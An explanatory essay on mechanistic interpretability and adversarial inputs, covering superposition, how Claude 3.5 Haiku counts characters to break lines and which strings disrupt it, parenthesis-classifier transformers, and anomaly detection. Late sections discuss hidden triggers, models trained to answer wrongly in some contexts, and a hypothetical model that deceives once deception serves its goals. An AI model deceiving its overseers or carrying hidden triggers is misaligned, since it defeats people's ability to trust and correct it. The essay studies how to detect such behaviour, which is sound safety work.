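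In the two-pixel example, the gradient is 2Qx, which is (6, 10) for the image (1, 0). A step in this direction, with the same length as adding 0.2 to both pixels, adds about 0.15 to the first pixel and 0.24 to the second. It raises the score to 6.89, compared with 6.84 for the eigenvector step. So the attacker does slightly better by following the gradient, without knowing that the score depends on whether the pixels are bright together.

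A failing input is therefore evidence of understanding only if it was derived from the explanation and causes more errors than inputs people could have made without it. A random mask of the same size is the weakest baseline. Comparing against a mask made from average images would show whether the weights contributed anything beyond the data.

A gradient search is better used to check an explanation's predictions. The researcher states in advance which changes should work and why, then compares them with what the search finds. Requiring the explanation to always beat the search would be unreasonable, because the search optimises for harm and the explanation is meant to describe how the network works.

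Researchers can also choose inputs that make the reasoning easier to check. Gradient attacks usually look like noise to people, so it's hard to tell which claim about the network they support. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools* describes a test in which researchers first predicted that a network wrongly associated a feature with a class, then pasted a natural image containing that feature into another picture to see whether the network would give the wrong label. If the label doesn't change, the predicted association is probably wrong or too weak to matter.

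### Useful patterns or interference?

A correct account of a network's ordinary computation should predict adversarial inputs if those inputs work because they contain patterns the network also uses on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues' results with relabelled images suggested that they do.

Pearce and colleagues see their masks as a simple version of what Ilyas and colleagues described. That description fits the mask for 3 well, since the mask comes from the same eigenvectors the network uses to classify real 3s. It fits the edge mask less well, because the weights at the edge contribute almost nothing when the network classifies an ordinary digit.

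*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) gives a different explanation. A layer can represent features such as fur, stripes or the colour of grass by assigning each one a direction in the space of its activations. In an arrangement called superposition, a layer with a few hundred activations represents many more features than that. The directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap slightly, and each active feature makes others look slightly active too. This unwanted effect, called interference, does little harm on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at a time.

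Suppose a network's stripe feature overlaps with 100 other features by 0.05 each, and stripe signals below 0.2 have no effect on the network's output. If an ordinary photograph fully activates three of those 100 features, the false stripe signal is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, which is too weak to matter. An attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.1 produces a false signal of 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the network responds as if there were stripes.

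Someone could correctly describe what each of the 101 features does, treat the overlaps as negligible, and predict the network's answers to ordinary photographs very well. They would still be surprised by the attack. Their explanation would be limited but not wrong, as long as they claimed only that the overlaps are negligible on ordinary inputs.

### How strong is the evidence for interference?

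Gorton and Lewis first tested their idea on toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 activations and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks, varying how often the features were active in the data. A network can overlap features more when they are seldom active, so this let them control the amount of superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs.

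They then reversed the experiment by training the toy networks partly on attacked inputs, a common defence called adversarial training. This made the networks harder to attack and reduced their superposition. Some became even harder to attack than their remaining superposition would suggest, so how features overlap probably matters, as well as how much.

The evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is weaker because nobody knows its true features or how to change its superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the versions that were harder to attack, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation. But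 adversarial training might also make activations vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to rebuild.

Gorton and Lewis also counted active features in ResNet18. In the last stage, an ordinary image activated about 126 features on average, and an image altered by projected gradient descent activated about 351. An attack that takes only one gradient step raised the count by almost 30% in the first stages, but only to 128 in the last. If every successful attack worked by activating many interfering features, we might expect a clearer rise in the last stage from the one-step attack too. Gorton and Lewis accept that there may be other causes, and that they can't tell how much of the vulnerability of real networks is due to superposition.

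The two explanations may also be compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned something useful from altered images because the alterations contained interfering combinations of useful features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the explanations differently. Adversarial training makes a network drop the kind of fragile features Ilyas and colleagues described, so the network has fewer features to fit in and less need to overlap them.

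Interference can be predictable if an explanation includes the overlaps between features. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained toy classifiers that had to represent many classes with a few activations. From the directions that the network assigned to the classes, they derived a formula for the most harmful small change to an input, then compared its predictions with the changes found by projected gradient descent. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the agreement was between 0.92 and 0.97, while random changes scored about 0. When the network had enough activations to keep the classes separate, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

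Checks like this make gradient search useful for testing an explanation. This one also shows that an account of typical computation could predict interference attacks if it described the angles between features as well as what each feature does. The stripe example omitted those angles because of a choice to treat small overlaps as zero.

The prediction was less successful for realistic classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to sort small colour photographs into ten classes, then tested how well the overlaps predicted an attack's effect on the scores of the classes it was not aimed at. In networks that had to pass everything through two activations, the correlation was 0.89, but these networks classified only about 59% of ordinary photographs correctly. With ten activations, accuracy rose to about 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Interference between classes in the last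 layer therefore explains little about attacks on the better classifiers, though interference in earlier layers may still matter. So if an explanation of such a classifier fails to predict an adversarial photograph, we can't tell from that failure alone whether the explanation omits something the network uses on ordinary photographs.

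## Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the text that disrupts it

Language models are much larger than digit classifiers, so researchers usually explain one skill at a time. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explained how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku ends lines in the right place, and then found short strings of characters that disrupt this. They knew from their explanation which parts of the model to examine, but they found one of the disruptive strings by looking at a different kind of text.

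Many emails, court rulings and source code files have lines with a fixed maximum width, and a word that would exceed the limit starts a new line. A language model continuing such a text has to predict the newline character that ends each line. People can see when they are running out of room, but the model receives only a series of numbers, each representing a token, which is a word or piece of a word. These numbers do not include the token's length in characters or the width of the page.

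The main example is a passage with a limit of 50 characters per line. Its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum". The line has 42 characters, which leaves 8, but "aluminum" needs 10 with a space before it and a full stop after it. The model should therefore predict a newline, and it gives one a probability of 0.79. Changing the atomic number to 50 makes the next word "tin", which fits.

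For a more systematic test, the researchers removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Claude predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Counting the characters

The mechanism relies mostly on attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, a head divides its attention among the tokens so far and takes most of its information from those with the largest shares.

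The activations for each token include information about its length from the start. Five heads in the first layer use this to estimate how many characters have appeared since the last newline. Each head attends mainly to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention on the newline therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains so far, and the head multiplies this number by an average token length of about four characters. For example, a head that attends mainly to the newline for four tokens contributes an estimate of about 16 characters. The head then adjusts its estimate if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average.

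The heads shift their attention away from the newline at different points, so together they give a finer estimate. Gurnee and colleagues measured its accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The five heads in the first layer reach 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

The model stores the character count as a position on a twisting curve rather than as a single quantity that grows along the line. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form this curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. Ten features cover different stretches of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this is an efficient compromise, because the model can tell nearby counts apart without very large activations or a separate dimension for each count.

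### Comparing the count with the width

At each newline, the model stores the width of the line that just ended, on a similar curve. Later heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare this width with the current count.

A clock face gives a simplified picture of the comparison. Suppose each character moves the hand by 2 degrees, so a count of 42 points to 84 degrees and a width of 50 points to 100 degrees. A head attends more strongly when two directions match, and the cosine of the angle between them measures the match. If the head first turns the count forward by 16 degrees, then:

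match = cos(2° × (width − count) − 16°)

The match is best when 8 characters remain, whatever the line width. If the count were stored along a straight line, an attention head could only multiply it by the width, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking near the line break.

The model's weights are consistent with this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues report in an archival version of the paper that the directions for count and width have a similarity of at most about 0.25 before they enter a boundary head. Inside the head, the similarity rises to almost 1 when the count is slightly less than the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

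Several boundary heads together give a good estimate of the space left on the line. One is not enough, because its output is similar when 5 characters remain and when 17 do. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that they would find others with different offsets.

Near its final layers, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate the words that fit from those that don't. The researchers used such a boundary to classify positions in real text. Given one position where a newline comes next and one where it doesn't, the boundary would rank the two correctly 91% of the time.

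### Changing the count by hand

To test whether the model uses the count found in its activations, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that hold the count from one early layer. The model became much worse at predicting newlines, but its other predictions hardly changed. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random dimensions.

They then changed the model's character count in the aluminum passage. At the last two tokens, in three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model predicted a newline. Changing the model's estimate of the space left on the line, which lies mostly in two dimensions, had the same effect. Casper accepts edits like these as one kind of evidence.

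These are good reasons to believe the account of ordinary line breaking, but they don't show what sort of text would make the model miscount.

### A marker from code-change files

The researchers looked for such text by examining what the counting heads do in a wider range of documents. Some were Git diffs, which list changes to code. Each changed section in a diff is introduced by a line that starts with "@@", some line numbers and another "@@", and a piece of the code may follow. A model may do better to start counting after this marker than at the newline before it.

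Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to "@@" instead in diffs. Gurnee and colleagues therefore inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the lines. The insertion disrupted the newline prediction. The heads still attended to the previous newline, but also to "@@".

Perhaps any two odd characters would have done this, so the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same place. Half consisted of one character repeated, which made no clear difference. Most strings changed the newline's probability only moderately, and it usually remained the most likely prediction. A few were much more disruptive:

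- @@
- two backticks
- a backtick and a comma
- \>>
- }}
- ;|
- ||

Most of these strings appear in code or separate one piece of text from another. Strings that affected the newline's probability more also tended to draw more of the counting heads' attention away from its usual targets.

This correlation supports the explanation, but it doesn't prove that the diverted attention caused the errors. A string like "}}" might make the passage look like code, which could affect both the attention and the prediction. A more direct test would be to stop the heads from attending to the inserted string and see whether the newline prediction returns.

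Better evidence comes from asking Claude to compare the lengths of two texts. Inserting "@@" into one of them could change the answer, whichever option came first. But if the text after "@@" was longer than the entire other option, Claude chose the other option as shorter. We would expect this if Claude were counting from the marker, and it is harder to explain as general confusion.

### What the explanation contributed

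Someone who knew only how Claude breaks lines in ordinary prose could have worked out that it would make mistakes if the counting heads attended to the wrong place, but would have had little reason to suspect that "@@" would cause this. The researchers needed to see how the heads behave on diffs to find that out. By contrast, Pearce and colleagues derived their attacks on digit classifiers from the weights, and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations imply that a pulse can stop a nerve from firing.

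The account did mention that the boundary heads can also work with separators other than a single newline, such as double newlines or vertical bars. A careful reader might have guessed from this that "||" could interfere with the count, but would have been less likely to guess that "@@" could.

Someone could also have found the failure without any explanation. An ordinary English keyboard can produce 95 characters, including the space, so there are only 9,025 two-character strings. A program could insert each of them into the aluminum passage and record what happened. The researchers' correct prediction of which heads the string would distract supports the explanation more than the failure itself does.

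An explanation is more useful as a guide when there are too many inputs to test, such as the about 60 billion billion possible strings of ten characters. Someone who knows which heads do the counting can run the model on a large collection of ordinary documents and look for places where those heads behave unusually. This finds only triggers that are in the collection or resemble something in it. It would probably miss the kind of hidden trigger that worries Casper most.

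Looking at more text can change researchers' view of what a head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) later re-examined one of the heads that measure line width in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it also links the parts of long words such as "interpretability" and the two parts of a year, since the model receives 1776 as "1" and "776". When they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head responded strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986. They could not see this limit in their examples or in their analysis of the head's features.

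This head measures line width in wrapped text, and its other jobs don't contradict that. But because it has those other jobs, it would be wrong to say that it exists to measure lines, just as it would be wrong to say that certain transistors in the 6502 chip exist to run *Donkey Kong*.

Luger and colleagues also had the opposite problem with another head. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. But many ordinary examples of the head's activity did not clearly fit this pattern. An explanation can predict a head's behaviour very well on sentences that researchers designed for it and still cover only part of what the head does.

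Running known attention heads on new text can reveal successes as well as failures. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words, and identified three heads that track how much of the sentence remains. They searched 10,000 passages of other text for similar activity and found it near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells.

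The DNA example led them to another experiment, on a different model. They gave it two random strings of equal length and found that it stored the length at the mark that closed each string. When they replaced the activations at those marks with activations from shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would end sooner. If Claude also stores lengths at closing marks, that may help explain why so many of the disruptive strings were separators, but this is a guess because the experiment didn't test Claude.

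### Do the gaps make the account wrong?

Gurnee and colleagues list several things that they did not study:

- how the model allows for uncertainty in its count
- how it estimates the width from several earlier lines
- how it adapts when the width varies within a document
- what it does when several likely next words have different lengths, or when a word consists of more than one token
- special cases such as footnotes in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and links in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text

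Most of these gaps only make the account incomplete. For example, the model might take the line width from the longest earlier line or from an average weighted toward recent lines, and the boundary heads could compare the count with either. The researchers also omitted some layers from their account of counting because attention had about four times as much effect on the count. The accuracy of the attention heads' estimate suggests that this approximation is reasonable.

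Long words are a more serious gap in the account. If the model predicts only the first piece of a word, it needs the length of the whole word to determine whether it fits. The researchers say this must involve additional complexity that they could not yet see. If the model turned out to handle long words differently, they would have to limit their account of the final step to short words.

How much the "@@" result counts against the account depends on the scope of the claim. Nearly all the evidence comes from wrapped prose, where "@@" hardly ever appears, and the account seems correct for such text. But the paper introduces line breaking as something models learn from source code as well as from emails and court rulings. A claim that the counting heads always attend to the previous newline would be wrong about diffs, which are a normal kind of text for a language model. The claim could be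 corrected to say that the heads attend to whatever marks the start of the count. This would leave the rest of the account intact and explain why a misplaced marker causes trouble.

### The count in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's weights, so they have looked for the same mechanism in models that anyone can download. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of 150 characters. They could read the character count from the activations of most models, with an R² of 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 for GPT-2. The count was clearest in the third layer or later, whereas in Claude it is accurate after two layers.

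Size did not determine how well a model broke lines. The largest version of GPT-2 predicted about 20% of newlines correctly, and the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%. Sinii and Balagansky think the training data probably matters more. They also found a twisting curve like Claude's. In the stronger models, their curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, which is close to the length of the lines they used, so its shape may partly reflect their choice of text.

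Their results show that the count is present in these models, but not that the models use it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that Llama-3.1-8B does. The model made much larger errors in placing line breaks when the three main dimensions of the curve were removed, but removing three random dimensions had no effect.

They also trained Llama to store its counts on a more regular curve, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they copied only the more regular counts into the original model, its error fell only to 12.9. So the training must also have improved something else, which a description of the curve alone leaves out.

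Llama's errors were larger on long lines and when few lines came before the current one. Todd and colleagues suggest that a model stores a count less accurately if that count was rare in training, which would make mistakes likely on long lines. Predicting this requires some knowledge of the training data as well as the mechanism, but the failure is much more ordinary than the one "@@" causes. None of the three teams that studied open models reports inserting "@@" into their text, so it is unclear whether those models have the same weakness.

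## Parenthesis classifiers that agree in training and differ elsewhere

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) to sort strings of parentheses into two classes. All of them learned to do this almost perfectly, but their answers differed on strings unlike those in the training data. These differences make it possible to test the claim that an account of a network's ordinary computation can be correct without predicting what the network does on other inputs.

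### Two rules for the same data

The networks had to label each string True or False, and two different rules give the right answer for every string in the training data. Let n be the length of the string, o(j) the number of opening parentheses among its first j symbols, and c(j) the number of closing ones. Then:

counting rule: True if o(n) = c(n)

nesting rule: True if o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

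The nesting rule is the usual one in mathematics and programming, where every closing parenthesis must match an earlier opening one. Both rules label "(())" True and "((()" False. They differ on "())(", which has two parentheses of each kind but breaks the nesting rule because its third symbol has nothing to close.

Li and colleagues kept strings like "())(" out of the training data. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. They trained networks with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads in each layer, and also varied the starting weights, the order of the examples and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same two kinds as the training data.

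Each network then labelled 1,000 test strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an order that breaks the nesting rule. A network that only counts will accept them all, while one that checks nesting will reject them all. The training data doesn't determine which rule is right, so neither answer is a failure in itself. But if a programmer used a counting network to check code, it would accept ")(".

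Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their answers to the test strings and found three clusters. One followed the counting rule and another leaned towards the nesting rule. The third accepted any string whose first symbol is "(", a rule the researchers had not expected.

The clusters are less tidy than this suggests. Sixty-six networks accepted every test string, but only three rejected every one, and only 28 rejected at least 90% of them. The three-layer networks varied especially widely.

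The statement "this network accepts balanced strings and rejects unbalanced ones" predicts all 270 networks' answers on ordinary strings, but not their answers on the test strings. An account of the computation should predict more. A network that checks nesting has to compare the totals of opening and closing parentheses throughout the string, even for "(())", while a network that counts needs only the totals at the end. The claim that a counting network checks nesting would therefore be wrong about how it processes ordinary strings too, even though it would predict the right answer for each of them.

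So the difference between counting and nesting does not show that an account of a mechanism can be correct without covering unusual inputs. Showing that would require a network with a mechanism that does not affect its ordinary answers, and the networks in the unexpected cluster may have such a mechanism.

### A check that never matters in training

Eighteen one-layer networks judged the test strings by their first symbol. They must have used more than the first symbol on ordinary strings, where their accuracy was at least 99%. Judging by the first symbol alone gives the right answer for all the True strings but only about half of the False ones, which would have made their accuracy about 75%.

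Li and colleagues suggest that these networks contain a leftover mechanism. Looking at the first symbol works better than guessing, so a network may learn to do it early in training. Later it learns to count and to suppress the old mechanism on ordinary strings, but the suppression fails on the test strings.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Weight decay tends to remove parts that a network no longer needs, and all 18 networks were among the 30 one-layer networks trained without it. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up counting. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting also seem to have classified test strings by the first symbol earlier in training. But Li and colleagues inferred the leftover mechanism from the networks' behaviour and did not isolate it in the weights.

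The same behaviour is also possible without any suppression. Suppose a network accepts a string only if the counts match *and* the first symbol is "(":

| Kind of string | Example | Counts match? | Starts with "("? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (()) | Yes | Yes | True |
| Training | ((() | No | Yes | False |
| Training | ))() | No | No | False |
| Test |)( | Yes | Yes | True |
| Test | )(() | Yes | No | False |

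In the training data, every string with equal numbers of "(" and ")" starts with "(", so the check on the first symbol never changes an answer. The test strings always have equal numbers, so the network, still applying the same rule, would decide every answer by the first symbol.

On either account, a researcher who studied such a network on ordinary strings could correctly report that it compares the counts and that this comparison determines its answers. Removing the first-symbol check would not change those answers, so a researcher who tested the network by ablating parts of it would have no reason to mention the check. The report would be limited without it, but wrong only if the researcher added that the network does nothing else.

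This is probably the clearest support in any of the cases for the view that the adversarial standard is too strict. It also shows that a stated scope may give little protection. The researcher would have to exclude strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, and wouldn't know to do so without having thought of such strings.

### Predicting the rule from ordinary strings

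However, Li and colleagues also found that, for many networks, the way a network processed ordinary strings revealed how it would treat the test strings.

A network gives its answer at a marker that follows the last parenthesis. Li and colleagues looked at how each attention head at that marker divided its attention among the parentheses. They called a position a violation if the string up to that point has more closing parentheses than opening ones. In "())(((", only the third symbol is a violation.

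Some heads gave every violation more attention than every other position, or less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it separated violations from other positions this way in at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both. A network doesn't need to do this to classify ordinary strings. A correctly nested string has no violations, and the network can reject any other training string because its numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ. They therefore guessed that a network with a hierarchical head had learned the nesting rule and would reject the test strings.

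Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the test strings, so the guess was usually right. However, about a third of the networks that rejected most test strings had no such head. One-layer networks never had a hierarchical head, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

The 96% is less impressive because only 2% of two-layer networks leaned towards counting, so "nesting" was a good guess for most of them anyway. Li and colleagues therefore also compared several ways to predict which networks would fall in the nesting cluster. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random network from that cluster above a random one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

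| Basis for the prediction | New networks | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had already seen networks with the same settings could predict best without looking inside them. For an unfamiliar combination of settings, that method was hardly better than guessing, while the heads still helped. But the general statistics did at least as well as the heads in both tests, and Li and colleagues computed them without using the idea of a violation. The activations clearly contain useful information about off-distribution behaviour, but it is less clear how much the researchers' understanding of nesting added.

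The researchers also knew from the start which two rules to look for. They found the first-symbol networks by examining answers to the test strings, not by predicting those answers from attention on ordinary strings.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. In training, the first auxiliary verb in a sentence was always the main one, so a model could learn to move either the first or the main auxiliary to the front. The two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives a question that starts with "Does", while moving the first gives one that starts with "Doesn't". Some models had an attention head that concentrated on the main auxiliary in ordinary sentences, and 76% of these models mostly moved the main auxiliary in sentences like the unicorn example. The published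 figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did so, so using the head to predict a model's behaviour is a fairly modest improvement on guessing "main" every time.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

If hierarchical heads help a network check nesting, disabling them should make it accept more of the test strings. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in a network to spread its attention evenly over the earlier symbols.

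The effect of the ablation depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads consistently attend more to violations. In networks with these heads, the ablation led to fewer test strings being rejected, as expected. Sign-matching heads attend more to violations only if the last symbol of the string is itself a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. In networks with these heads, the ablation led to *more* test strings being rejected. The presence of sign-matching heads indicated that a network had learned the nesting rule, but the heads interfered with its use of the rule.

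Similarly, a street with ten fire engines has probably suffered more fire damage than a street with one, so the number of engines predicts damage well. But sending engines away to reduce the damage would make it worse.

The reversal depends on how the heads are classified. Li and colleagues found it when they classified heads by their behaviour on the test strings, where a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings switched to consistently favouring violations. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings instead, ablation tended to reduce rejections for both types. So the heads that clearly worked against the rule are not exactly the ones used for the predictions from ordinary data, although the presence of heads that worked against the rule was also correlated with nesting. In the question task, ablating the relevant heads had almost no effect.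 Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

Causal tests on ordinary strings also did not reliably predict effects on the test strings. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed the answers to test strings a great deal. The correlation between the two effects across networks was 0.24, though a strong correlation was perhaps unlikely because the effect on ordinary strings was nearly always tiny. Li and colleagues suspect that other parts of the network can make up for the loss on ordinary strings but not on unusual ones. If so, a researcher who runs ablations only on ordinary data may dismiss a head that matters a lot on other data.

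An explanation can therefore predict unusual behaviour without giving its cause. A causal account can also pass its tests on ordinary data and still fail to predict unusual behaviour. The first possibility is awkward for the adversarial standard. Someone who wrongly believed that sign-matching heads carry out the nesting rule could use that belief to construct the string "())(" and correctly predict that a network will reject it. If that person wanted the network to count, the rejection would even be a failure found with the help of the wrong explanation.

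Li and colleagues are content with this because they take an instrumentalist view, on which a scientific concept needs only to yield good predictions. That view is reasonable for choosing which of several networks to use but risky for repairing one, because strengthening the sign-matching heads to improve nesting would probably make it worse.

The method also needs many networks whose behaviour is already known. Li and colleagues had hundreds and knew how each treated the test strings, so they could learn which patterns go with which rule. A company with one very large model has no such collection, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be hard to extend to such models. They also cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which causal features predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than non-causal ones did, so the features that predict a model's behaviour can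 also be the ones that cause it.

### Several explanations for one network

Requiring causal evidence may still leave a researcher with too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list and test every candidate explanation of certain kinds.

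There are several ways to build "exclusive or" from simpler operations, including these two:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The first version checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The second version checks separately for the two cases in which only one input is 1. Both versions always give the same final answer, but their intermediate results differ. When A and B are both 1, the first version's intermediate result for "A or B" is 1, while both intermediate results in the second version are 0.

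To test an algorithm, Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that might hold its intermediate results, then changed those neurons' activations and checked whether the network's output changed as the algorithm implied. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they had 159 perfect ways to match their steps to the network's neurons. The researchers also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85 such circuits, and 25 different logic-gate interpretations that fitted the activations exactly.

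In some of the matches, both algorithms may be present, because a network can compute the same thing in more than one way. A researcher who has found one of them would still be wrong to believe it is *the* explanation. It is also unclear how far the result extends to large networks. They have many more places in which to find a match, but complicated tasks may also rule out more candidates, and nobody can list all the candidates to check.

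Méloux and colleagues say researchers could still accept any explanation that predicts or controls a network well enough, or could adopt stricter criteria and combine several kinds of evidence.

The adversarial standard would not help to choose between the two algorithms, because they give the same answer for every pair of inputs. It helps more when explanations agree on ordinary inputs but disagree on others, as counting and nesting do. A network's answer to "())(" is better evidence about which of them it uses than its answers to a million training strings.

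### Checking for the usual reason

An explanation that covers only ordinary behaviour can still be useful on a strange input, because people may be able to tell that the explanation no longer applies. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, proposes using explanations this way.

Its main example is a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. On a set of cases without tampering, the model often predicts that the diamond will stay in view. Researchers explain how the model arrives at this prediction, perhaps by finding that it represents a stable object reflecting light into the cameras. Later the model makes the same prediction in a case where a robber will swap the diamond for a fake. The cameras will still show what looks like the diamond, but only because the robber copied its appearance.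 If the model represents the robbery, the usual explanation does not account for its prediction, and an alarm can prompt someone to investigate.

More generally, let f(x) be some measure of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted data, f(x) varies around an average, and the explanation accounts for this variation. For a new input, the method checks how much of the difference between f(x) and that average the same explanation accounts for. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this method looks for unusual processing, so it can flag a normal-looking input and pass a strange one.

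Nobody has to predict the robbery, and people don't have to understand the explanation as long as a program can compare it with the model's activations. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* suggests that finding an explanation people can understand is probably much harder than finding any explanation.

The proposal recommends hidden triggers as a test case. The detector receives the input containing the trigger and only has to recognise that something unusual has happened. ARC expects this to be far easier than finding the trigger in advance, which is what people had to do in Casper's test with trojans.

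The first-symbol networks show how the method could work. When such a network answers False to an ordinary string, it does so because the counts of opening and closing parentheses differ. It also answers False to ")(()", but there the counts match, so the usual reason is missing. A detector based only on counting could flag this answer without any information about the first-symbol check.

The detector's main weakness is that it misses errors the model makes in its usual way. A counting network accepts "())(" for the same reason it accepts "(())", because the counts match, so the detector has nothing to flag even though the answer is wrong under the nesting rule. Similarly, in the vault example, the model may have learned a notion of "the same diamond" that works in ordinary cases but also applies to a good enough fake. It would then predict in the usual way that the diamond was safe, even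 after the real one was gone.

One response is to make the test stricter, so that a new output passes only if every partial explanation that is sufficient for the trusted data also accounts for that output. Suppose a model works out in each case whether honesty or deception serves its goals, and in training the result is always honesty. A partial explanation can treat that result as fixed and still account for everything the model did in training. When the model first deceives someone, this partial explanation fails and the test flags the output, even though a fuller explanation covers both the honest and the deceptive cases.

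This would probably not help with the counting network, which does not evaluate anything that could come out differently. Its mistake is less worrying, though, because people can recognise a badly nested string and train the network to reject it. A stricter test may also cause more false alarms. For example, if a robber uses an unfamiliar drill and the model foils the robbery in a new way, the test might raise an alarm because the diamond is safe for a slightly unusual reason.

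So far, experiments have tested simpler detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports tests on models deliberately trained to give wrong answers in some contexts. The detectors learned what was normal from the models' internal features, without a full explanation of the behaviour. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none was effective for all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be good enough when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

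ARC has turned to other problems. In 2022 it thought the greatest technical risk was in finding the explanations, more than in defining what counts as one or checking outputs against them. It now focuses mainly on beating random sampling, a goal set out in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the first result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks still to come. In June 2026, Michael Winer of ARC wrote that ARC had mostly set anomaly detection aside for now, and that nobody had managed to turn the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

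In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes a more ambitious use for explanations. He plans to explain why a model behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then change the training accordingly. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

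This plan needs explanations of ordinary behaviour that also cover other inputs. The counting networks give some reason for hope, since anyone who knows that a network only compares totals can predict that it will accept "())(". The first-symbol networks would be harder, because an explanation can account for all of their answers in training and still leave out the check that decides their answers to the test strings. Researchers would therefore also have to look for parts of the network that make no difference in training.

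## Explanations of language models that fail on ordinary or reworded text

The parenthesis classifiers disagreed only on strings that never occurred in training, so an explanation could omit those strings and still be right about the rest. Some explanations of language models fail even on the kind of sentence they are supposed to cover. The model answers correctly, but the explanation predicts a different answer.

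### A million pairs of sentences

An early search for such sentences, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), dates from July 2024, and its models are now history. Two of the three circuits it examines came from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and the third from a small model with only four layers. Other researchers had published each circuit as an explanation of one task:

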